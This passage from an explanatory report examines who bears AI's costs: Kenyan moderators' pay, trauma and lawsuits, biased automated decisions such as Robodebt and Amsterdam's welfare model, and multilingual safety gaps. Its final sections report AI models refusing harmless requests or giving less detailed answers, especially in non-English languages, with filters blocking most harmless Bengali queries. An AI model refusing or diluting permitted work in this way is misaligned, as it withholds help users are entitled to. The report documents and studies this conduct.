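Other data workers earned much less. Two Teleperformance workers in the same audit worked 45 to 48 hours a week for salaries of 30,000 and 36,000 shillings. The lowest-paid workers on Sama's OpenAI contract took home $1.32 an hour after tax, while TIME reported that the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52.

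Some good evidence also suggests that these jobs raise incomes. In a randomised trial in Nairobi, published in 2021, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that applicants who received Sama's training and a job referral later earned more than those who received neither. The trial studied income and employment, so it does not show whether the extra money makes up for damage to workers' health.

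Moderators seldom have the flexibility that companies claim as another benefit of this work. A student or parent may well accept lower pay for tasks they can do at midnight, but the contracts in the audit let supervisors assign moderators' shifts at any time of day or night. Of the 67 people who answered Pidoux and colleagues' question about where they worked, 37 worked only on site.

### Psychological harm

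Most of the clinical evidence concerns social-media moderation. The psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya examined 144 of the 185 former Facebook moderators who were then suing Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that all 144 had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and that 81 percent had severe or extremely severe symptoms. Many still had signs of PTSD and major depression a year after leaving the job, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*.

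A doctor made these diagnoses, so they are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers. But the moderators volunteered for the examination and had money at stake in the case, and Kanyanya had no comparison group. Some moderators came from countries with recent wars, which can themselves cause PTSD. The results are good evidence that many of these 144 people are ill, but they can't show what share of all moderators become ill or how much of the illness comes from the job.

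For some moderators, the two causes are hard to separate even in principle. A moderator from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, told AlgorithmWatch that he had to judge posts about the war in his home region while software scored his speed and accuracy. Many posts were ambiguous, and low scores reduced his bonus. That gives moderators like him a reason to guess what the software expects, which could also lead to worse decisions for the people the posts endanger.

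Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 people, all but three of them moderators. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 54 reported high emotional stress and 56 reported low pay. The African Content Moderators Union distributed the questionnaire, and 67 respondents were out of work, so people with grievances are probably over-represented.

There is less evidence on AI training. Six in ten respondents to the WageIndicator survey found their work mentally exhausting, but many data workers label ordinary things such as street scenes, and mental exhaustion is not necessarily a disorder. Some workers describe much worse effects. Michael Geoffrey Asia annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day, then worked a second job writing messages for sex chatbots. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), he says he developed insomnia and PTSD. The risk depends more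 on the material than on the job title, so a person who labels abuse for a filter probably faces much the same risk as a moderator who views it on Facebook.

Research that mixes the two groups can blur this difference. The labour rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites Equidem's finding of 60 incidents of psychological harm among 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. One person can report several incidents, so the 60 incidents may involve fewer than 60 workers. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

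Meta says it requires contractors to provide on-site support from trained practitioners around the clock, and Sama has said that its workers had unlimited mental health support. Yet 47 of the 63 respondents in Pidoux and colleagues' survey reported a lack of psychological support. Both accounts could be partly true. Some workers on the OpenAI contract told TIME that counsellors were available but that they had too little time to see them. A Sama schedule filed in a later court case set aside 28 minutes a day for well-being, as Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

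Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about disturbing topics and lets them stop a task at any time. This protection is useful, but workers who are paid per task lose income when they use it.

Counselling mostly helps workers after they have been exposed to harmful content. Employers could also reduce the exposure by limiting the hours each worker spends on violent material or by changing how it looks. In a 2019 experiment at Google, reviewers were in a somewhat better mood when they saw images in shades of grey than when they saw them in colour.

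### Why data workers have little power

Many data workers are well educated. All five union officials who worked with Pidoux and colleagues have university degrees, as do most of WageIndicator's respondents. Data workers have little power mainly because of their legal position.

Secrecy agreements make it risky for workers to discuss their jobs with each other or in public. The agreements that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered from Sama define confidential information so broadly that a worker could breach them by describing her own hours and tasks. They last for five years after the job ends and let the company seek a court order against anyone who breaks them. Sama did not give the two workers copies when it hired them. When one of them later asked for hers, the first version she received lacked the page with the five-year term and the clause on court orders.

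Subcontracting makes it hard to know whom to hold responsible. The technology company sets the rules and usually supplies the software, while the contractor signs the employment contract and can say that the client controls the budget. Job titles can also hide the work. Teleperformance hired one worker as a "customer service representative" but also had her moderate content. Someone with that title may struggle to show that her job exposed her to traumatic material.

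Migrant moderators are in an even weaker position. Facebook needed people who could read the languages of several African countries, so Sama brought many of them to Nairobi. When the moderation work there ended in 2023, many of these migrants lost their work permits along with their jobs, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. A migrant moderator who complains may therefore risk her right to stay in the country.

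A client can also take its work elsewhere. After moderators sued in Kenya, Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana, where The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) says workers face even worse conditions. Platforms can leave faster because they have no office to close. In March 2024, Scale AI's Remotasks shut the accounts of thousands of African data workers, according to Data Workers' Inquiry. Contracts at Sama also made workers easy to drop. One moderator had two one-year renewals, then one for a week, then one for three months.

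### Meta and the Kenyan courts

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, union busting and inadequate mental health support. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a company registered in the United States and Ireland, but a judge rejected this argument in February 2023.

By then Meta was ending its moderation work at Sama, and more than 200 people lost their jobs as a result. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. They alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel (now part of Teleperformance), not to hire anyone who had moderated for Sama. The three companies deny the claims.

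That June a judge issued interim orders that treated Meta as the moderators' true employer, partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. He also ordered Meta to provide the moderators with medical and psychiatric care. Mediation failed later that year, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. Meta lost its appeal over jurisdiction in September 2024, so both cases could go to trial.

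The cases moved slowly after that. The court postponed rulings due in February 2026 (Capital FM, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners*, 2026). In April it ordered a Meta director to answer questions about her sworn statement and refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim (Capital FM, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The moderators, by then a group of 187, were still waiting for a hearing date almost four years after Motaung sued.

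Moderators in the United States reached a settlement much faster. One sued Facebook in September 2018, and in May 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 current and former moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. Each was to receive at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim more. The Kenyan moderators are asking for far more per person, which may make a settlement harder to reach. Reports of the total they are seeking range from 25.9 billion shillings (about $200 million) to $1.6 billion. The higher figure matches the fund demanded in a separate lawsuit over hate speech, so some reporters may have confused the two cases.

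Sama kept working for Meta after 2023, mainly labelling data for AI. In February 2026 Sama workers told journalists that they had seen intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta ended the contract about two months later, as Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) recounts, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs. The timing makes retaliation plausible but does not prove it, because a client might also leave over a leak or bad publicity. The labelling served mainly to improve a product, so the workers' exposure was not strictly a safety burden, but they had the same contractor and similar secrecy agreements.

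Muthoni reported in August that thirty former Sama workers had filed another lawsuit. They want the court to cancel their secrecy agreements and order compensation of 100 million shillings each (about $770,000). One says his tasks consisted of sexual material from the first day, although his job description had not mentioned it. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called in November for compensation, investigations and tighter rules on outsourcing.

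Moving a content review contract elsewhere may weaken the legal claims of people who never worked for the contractor. In a lawsuit over hate speech, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group allege that Facebook's algorithms spread incitement during the war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the court agreed to hear the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed in December 2022. Sama, the contractor, stopped that work three months later. If the centre had closed before they filed, the court would have had one less reason to hear the case.

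Kenya's government faces a difficult choice between enforcing workers' rights and keeping outsourcing jobs. Gathimba argues that it has effectively sided with Meta because it wants the jobs, and Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* accuses Meta of lobbying to change the law. Kenya does need the jobs, and a thousand people lost theirs when Meta left. But if every country that enforces workers' rights loses the contracts, the work will move to the places that enforce them least, much as data-centre developers who try several counties tend to build where resistance is weakest. International supply-chain rules could reduce this pressure by applying wherever a contractor is based.

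### Expert annotators and AI feedback

As models improve, developers need fewer people to label simple images and more specialists who can find a mistake in a proof or a diagnosis. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team, and said it would increase its number of specialists tenfold. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, said that year that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. That is almost 40 times the $2.20 an hour that the Kenyan moderators say they received.

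Developers have also replaced some human ratings with ratings by AI. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer using a list of written principles, and rewrites it. A model, instead of a human rater, then compares pairs of answers and chooses the less harmful one. People still wrote about 42,000 of the harmful requests, and a model wrote about 140,000 more. People also still rated answers for helpfulness.

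Using AI to rate content should reduce the amount of abuse that people have to read. But people still need to check the AI's ratings, and a larger share of the cases they see is likely to be difficult. They may also be needed longest for languages in which developers have little data, including many African languages.

AI companies save money by paying for fewer ratings, while the workers who did them bear the losses. The new jobs go to experts, who usually have other ways to earn a living. Edwin Mwaura has labelled data in Kenya for eight years and told WageIndicator that employers in other fields do not value his experience. After Meta left, the Data Labelers Association met workers who planned to leave Nairobi because they could no longer support themselves there. A former moderator may also still be ill. If she signed an agreement like those Tighanimine and colleagues recovered, she cannot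 safely tell a new employer what she did at work for five years after leaving.

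## Automated decisions and who pays for their errors

Every automated system makes mistakes, however carefully workers label its training data. As with the fraud detector described earlier, a system can harm groups unequally even when its error rates for them are similar. The total harm depends on whom the system screens, how often it errs, how much harm each error does, and how often someone corrects the errors.

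burden = people × share screened × error rate × (1 − share corrected) × cost per error

Here is an invented example with two groups of equal size.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Screened | 60%, or 6,000 | 10%, or 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5% of those, or 300 | 4% of those, or 40 |
| Corrected | 30% of errors, or 90 | 80% of errors, or 32 |
| Left harmed | 210 | 8 |

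Group A has 26 times as many people left harmed as group B, but an auditor who compared only the error rates would find a gap of one percentage point. Heavier screening multiplies the number of people harmed in group A by 6, weaker correction by 3.5, and the higher error rate by only 1.25. Cutting group A's error rate to 4 percent would still leave 168 people harmed, while screening it as lightly as group B would leave 35.

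Cost can widen the gap further, since losing the same sum hurts a poorer household more, as with higher electricity bills.

### A health algorithm with the wrong target

An error rate also depends on what the designers count as an error. Many US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted patients' costs rather than how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as needing less help.

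Black patients at the score that automatically qualified them for the programme had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients at the same score. Choosing patients by illness instead of predicted cost would have raised the Black share of those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed an audit that compared its predictions with actual costs.

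The harm here came from overlooking people, so screening more of them would not have been a burden. The fix was fairly simple. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version of the algorithm that predicted a mix of cost and health, and the measured bias fell by 84 percent. They tested this version on existing records and did not measure how many patients later got better care.

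### The Dutch childcare scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and used a risk model to help choose which claims to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. In 2021, the government resigned over the scandal.

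Once screening had put a parent under suspicion, the repayment rules made the consequences severe. For years, officials could demand a whole year's allowance back from a parent who had failed to document a small part of her costs. A parent with €12,000 in allowance and €300 in missing payments could owe the full €12,000. Poorer parents received a larger allowance for the same childcare, so they had more to repay. Officials also refused normal payment plans to parents whom they accused of intent or gross negligence. A more accurate model would have flagged fewer innocent parents without changing the penalties.

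Correction has been slow and expensive. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament, reports 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025 and a cost of €6.9 billion for the recovery operation. Victims had received an average of about €40,400 after a full assessment, and six in ten had received the minimum of €30,000. According to a separate answer to the Tweede Kamer, a family that used every scheme except the one for additional damage got about €117,500 in money and support.

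The recovery operation also made errors, initially turning away 14,805 parents whom it later recognised as victims, about a third of the total. Courts ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed the deadline 14,083 times.

More than 20,000 parents had claimed compensation for additional damage by June 2026. Without intervention, the original committee would have needed another 10 to 20 years to work through its queue, according to a letter from the minister responsible (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that most parents now choose a foundation that settles about 300 claims a month but needs to settle at least 675. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller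 toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it will probably miss that date and that each year of delay costs about €200 million.

Some of the compensation may have gone to the wrong people. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which would be nearly half of those it recognised. Officials had ignored internal warnings, and real victims waited longer as a result, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry calls the report incorrect and incomplete. It argues that its mailing records show only that parents were sent a standard letter, not how they responded, and it refuses to reassess everyone. The number of victims is therefore uncertain, though nobody disputes that there were many thousands.

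### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic, not machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare department took income figures from people's tax records, spread them evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income those people had reported each fortnight. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, calls the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

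Suppose a woman earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her A$15,600 averages A$600 over 26 fortnights, so the system counts A$600 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she correctly reported none. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150, the system calculates an overpayment of A$225 a fortnight and a debt of A$2,925. Someone who earned A$600 every fortnight would face no such error. The method's errors therefore fell on people with irregular work, even though it applied the same calculation to everyone.

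Recipients then had to explain the discrepancy, and those who could not owed the money. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but a successful appeal cancelled only one person's debt, and the scheme continued to use the same calculation.

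The government later refunded or cancelled the debts, and a 2021 settlement added A$112 million. A royal commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was illegal or had been reckless about whether it was lawful. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million.

About 125,000 people have registered for this money, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. After the litigation funder's A$35 million commission, the average payment can be at most about A$3,500. People who repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing further evidence. Those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the claim harmed them.

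Claimants with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Relatives can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to a death that made them mentally ill. But claimants have to supply evidence, and Services Australia says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that it does not expect these payments to start until mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. People who need money quickly, or who no longer have their records, have a reason to accept the smaller sum.

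Compensation can reduce a poor person's benefits if the welfare system counts it as income. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Australian Government has promised to prevent this.

### Arrests after facial recognition

Facial recognition errors that lead to arrest seem to be much rarer than false welfare debts, but each one can do far more harm. Police submit a picture of a suspect, and the software returns the most similar faces in a database, whether or not the culprit is in it. An innocent person it selects will look like the suspect, so if officers then show her photograph to a witness, the witness may well identify her too. This makes the bad match look independently confirmed.

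In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The number could be higher, because suspects may never learn that police used facial recognition.

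In 2023, the New York Times counted six known cases of people falsely accused of a crime after a facial recognition match, and all six were Black. Six cases are too few to measure a racial gap, but two factors could help explain one. Black Americans are over-represented in databases of arrest photographs, so searches of those databases are more likely to include them. Many algorithms also falsely matched pairs of Black or Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces in a 2019 test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, though the differences were much smaller for some of the best algorithms.

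Rules about checking face recognition matches help only if officers follow them. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed he had not been at the bank. In his lawsuit, he says that under the Florence police department's own policy, a match was a lead, not proof of identity. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). The ruling gives police a reason to look for other evidence before making an arrest, though Osorio still has to prove his case.

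### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it designed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, have a larger share of them be justified, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age.

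The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm was still biased, but the direction of the bias depended on how it was measured. This finding comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis that the city helped journalists carry out.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
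| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the last because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

No amount of tuning would normally make all these measures equal. Let p be the share of a group whose applications need investigation, t the share of those that the model catches, and f the share of its flags that are wrong. Then the share of blameless applicants whom it flags is

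p ÷ (1 − p) × f ÷ (1 − f) × t

If f and t are the same for two groups but p differs, the result must differ too. The figures in the table imply that p was about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch ones. That difference may not be real, since it rests on officials' possibly biased judgements of who needed investigation.

The city chose to equalise the second measure, which spreads needless investigations evenly over all applicants. It retrained the model, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had needed investigation and more to those whose files had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap nearly vanished in tests, but the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

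In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding those whose applications needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city probably caused the extra flags by setting the threshold too low. More than half of the training files had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed, and with so few applications, chance may have played a part.

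The city dropped the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The project manager wanted another year of testing but could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In September 2025, the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, still described the model as fairer than its caseworkers on almost all sensitive characteristics.

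In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, had asked the city to stop. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, which is about who is screened. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such opposition also exists outside Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which even a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

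### Language models

Language models can read a CV or a patient's message, so organizations can use them for decisions that older software could not handle. Researchers usually test them for bias by changing only a detail that signals a person's group, such as a name, and asking for the decision again.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models scored women higher than men with similar records, and scored Black men lower. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used applications for teaching jobs and found that most models moderately favoured women and minority candidates. A test of one tool on one kind of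 job is therefore weak evidence about another. Charlotte Burrows, writing in the collection by Akinwumi and colleagues, sensibly advises employers to test a tool on their own data and keep monitoring it.

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied the description of the patient. The models were more likely to recommend advanced scans for patients described as rich. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. A model can therefore burden a group by recommending too much care as well as too little.

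Removing names and labels does not solve the problem, because the way people write also carries information about them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models statements in African American English and standard American English and asked them to judge the speakers, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial with no other evidence, they convicted 69 percent of these speakers, against 62 percent of speakers of standard American English. Training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but had not removed this hidden bias. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found a similar prejudice against speakers of regional dialects in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against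 Speakers of German Dialects*.

The way patients write can change the medical advice an AI model gives them. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces and uncertain or dramatic language to patients' messages. The models became 7 to 9 percent more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home. People who are anxious or who write in a second language could lose care as a result.

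All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and most of the decisions were hypothetical. They show that error rates can differ between groups, but they don't measure how many people real employers or hospitals have screened, or how many mistakes people caught.

### The comparison with human decisions

People are biased too. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back, a gap about as large as the ones An and colleagues found in language models. Amsterdam's caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and the city went back to relying on them when it dropped Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center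 that dropping it was also a decision, since the old process had its own biases.

An algorithm can sometimes do better than people. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulated bail decisions in New York City and estimated that an algorithm could jail up to 42 percent fewer defendants than judges did without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The repair of the health-care algorithm suggests that rerunning a program with a different target is also easier than retraining thousands of doctors.

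Someone has to look for bias in an algorithm before it can be corrected. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. The journalists had fought for more than a year to get material about such models elsewhere. An algorithm that outsiders cannot examine is no easier to correct than a caseworker, and it can repeat one mistake across a whole country, as Robodebt did.

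Adding a human reviewer may not help much either. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. When the AI strongly favoured one racial group, participants chose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time.

Automation narrowed a racial gap in lending under the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave small US businesses emergency loans during the pandemic. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that online lenders with automated systems made about 17 percent of all the loans but 54 percent of those to Black-owned businesses. Conventional banks lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating their processing. Automation made small loans cheaper to handle and gave staff fewer chances to act on prejudice.

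The government guaranteed Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) loans, so the software mostly had to process applications, not predict who would repay. Speed also had a drawback, since *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) found more signs of fraud among online lenders' loans. Still, many eligible businesses got money that a slower, more selective process might have denied them.

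## Safety measures that protect some people less or cost them more

AI safety measures involve a trade-off like that of the emergency loan programme, which could not stop every fraud without turning away some honest businesses. A filter that stops more abuse usually stops more harmless messages too, and a company that keeps a powerful model from criminals also keeps it from people who would use it to defend themselves. Some communities with little power get less protection than others and still bear more of the burden.

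### Protection outside English

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and many add a guard model, a separate AI system that checks messages for harmful content. Chatbots and guard models both learn these tasks from examples, most of them in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count that found 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

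*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. Researchers had studied English almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most common language. In 2024, 118 papers covered only English and 35 covered other languages. The gap was only five papers in 2020, but the imbalance has not clearly got worse, because the share of papers covering other languages moved between about 14 and 27 percent over the five years without a steady trend. Of 24 leading models with published reports, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and testing.

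The imbalance is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training. Bengali is often counted as one, though about 230 million people speak it as their first language. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) found that only 7 of 27 safety benchmarks focused on such languages, and 18 did not account for dialects or for people who mix languages.

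The gap in protection has probably shrunk since 2023, when researchers found that GPT-4's safeguards failed on less than 1 percent of harmful requests in English but 79 percent in low-resource languages. The 79 percent figure counts a request as a failure if any of several languages produced a harmful answer, so it overstates the risk in a single language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports much lower rates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In Yoruba, 24 percent of the answers to one set of requests were unsafe, but that was only six answers, and no Yoruba speaker had checked them.

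A joint test by government AI institutes also found a fairly small gap between English and other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, had people grade answers from two models in ten languages. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result, and on privacy the models did worse in English than in other languages. Safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to override them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The institutes mostly translated existing test questions, so they could have missed dangers specific to one place.

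Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, started from local dangers instead. They used questions by 155 professionals in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, to generate safety rules and conversations in which a chatbot either followed the rules or broke them. Fifteen models then had to spot the violations. The score, known as F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

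where precision is the share of flagged conversations that really broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking conversations that the model flagged. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | All in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98 | 83 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 88 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
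| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |

PolyGuard performed equally poorly in all the languages. The other three did better when the rules stayed in English, so developers could improve protection with little effort by not translating them, but local speakers would then find the rules harder to check. Some of the drop may come from bad translation, because Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages.

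One explanation is that models do not fully connect harmful requests in different languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that the internal patterns produced by requests in low-resource languages are only weakly linked to the patterns that safety training shaped in English. This evidence is a correlation, so it does not prove that the weak link causes the failures.

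Other failures come from missing local knowledge. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. A benchmark translated from English would probably not cover those products. The paper also cites evidence that adapting a model to a new language can weaken its safety training even when all the new text is harmless. A university or small company that builds a chatbot for its own community may therefore have to pay for safety work that English speakers get with the original model.

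### When safety training makes answers less useful

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, found that users of languages with weak safeguards often get less helpful answers as well, even though they might expect fewer needless refusals. The researchers paired each of four models with a version of it that no longer refused requests. Both versions answered harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful.

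cost of safety in a language = share of questions on which the judge preferred the version without refusals

extra cost = cost in that language − cost in English

If the judge preferred the version without refusals on 40 percent of English questions and 52 percent of Korean ones, the extra burden on Korean speakers would be 12 percentage points. The judge compares each model only with another version of itself in the same language, so writing poor Korean does not by itself raise a model's measured burden.

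Safeguards reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English, and many of those languages also had weaker protection. In most of the models, Chinese speakers got about as much protection as English speakers but still lost more helpfulness. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards seldom worked there.

Refusals explained most of the loss in helpfulness on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the models usually answered, but the safety-trained versions gave less detail and fewer practical steps. A company that counts only refusals would miss this loss, and so would users, because they never see the better answer. Yoon and colleagues relied on machine translation and AI judges, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

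Mustafa and Wu found that only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured needless refusals or false alarms. One of those five tested filters that block statistically unusual text. A filter trained mainly on English classifies ordinary Bengali as unusual, and the filters tested blocked 87 percent of harmless questions in Bengali and 98 percent of harmless questions that mixed languages.

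### How a filter learns to flag harmless speech

The same problem can arise within English. A toxicity classifier can pick up bias from the posts its developers choose and from the labels people give those posts.

Suppose 10 percent of the posts in a training set are abusive, but the share is 60 percent among posts containing the word "gay" because the developer searched for attacks on gay people to include. A simple classifier will learn that the word is strong evidence of abuse. It may give "I am a gay man" a 60 percent chance of being abusive, though people who write that sentence are rarely attacking anyone.

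Suppose the labellers wrongly mark 20 percent of harmless posts in African American English as offensive, but only 10 percent of harmless posts in other English. A classifier that copies their labels exactly will repeat both error rates. It will also score 100 percent on any test that uses the same people's labels, so the developer will see nothing wrong.

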